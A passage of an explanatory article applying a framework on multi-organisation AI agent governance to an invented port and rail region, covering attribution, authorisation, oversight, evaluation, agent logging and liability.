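Two terminals with one owner fall under the first heading. The invented region would fall under the second if its four operators signed an agreement, and would be closer to the third if they didn't. An operator can also misjudge which heading applies to it. If a freight company starts using an AI agent to book slots at P, the port's controller will be interacting with an agent that P does not govern, even though nothing at P has changed.

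The framework lists four tasks that become harder as more organisations are involved. In the region, attribution means finding out whose controller caused the full yard. Authorisation means knowing whether A's controller is allowed to request trains from S, and how many. Oversight means staff can follow the controllers' actions quickly enough to step in. Evaluation means testing the controllers together as well as one at a time.

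Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent should log what it inferred from a message as well as what it received, which would help with the first of these tasks with little extra work. If B's records show "20 metres per second" arriving and "20 knots" going into the plan, engineers can see at once where the error began. The agreement between the region's operators would have to give investigators access to all four logs, since each company could otherwise keep its own private.

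They also note that dismissal and legal liability don't deter an AI agent, so an identifiable party has to answer for each agent. For a controller at A, that party would most naturally be A's operator, which could then recover money from its supplier under their contract. An agreement can settle this in advance. It is much less clear who should answer when every controller followed the agreed rules and the region still came to a halt. The operators could share that cost in proportion to their traffic, which would at least give them all a reason to test the rules first.

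The framework is an untested synthesis of research and industry advice. It covers only agents built on language models and makes no policy recommendations. But it identifies where an operator's own control ends, which is a good place to start writing the agreement between operators whose controllers exchange traffic every few minutes.
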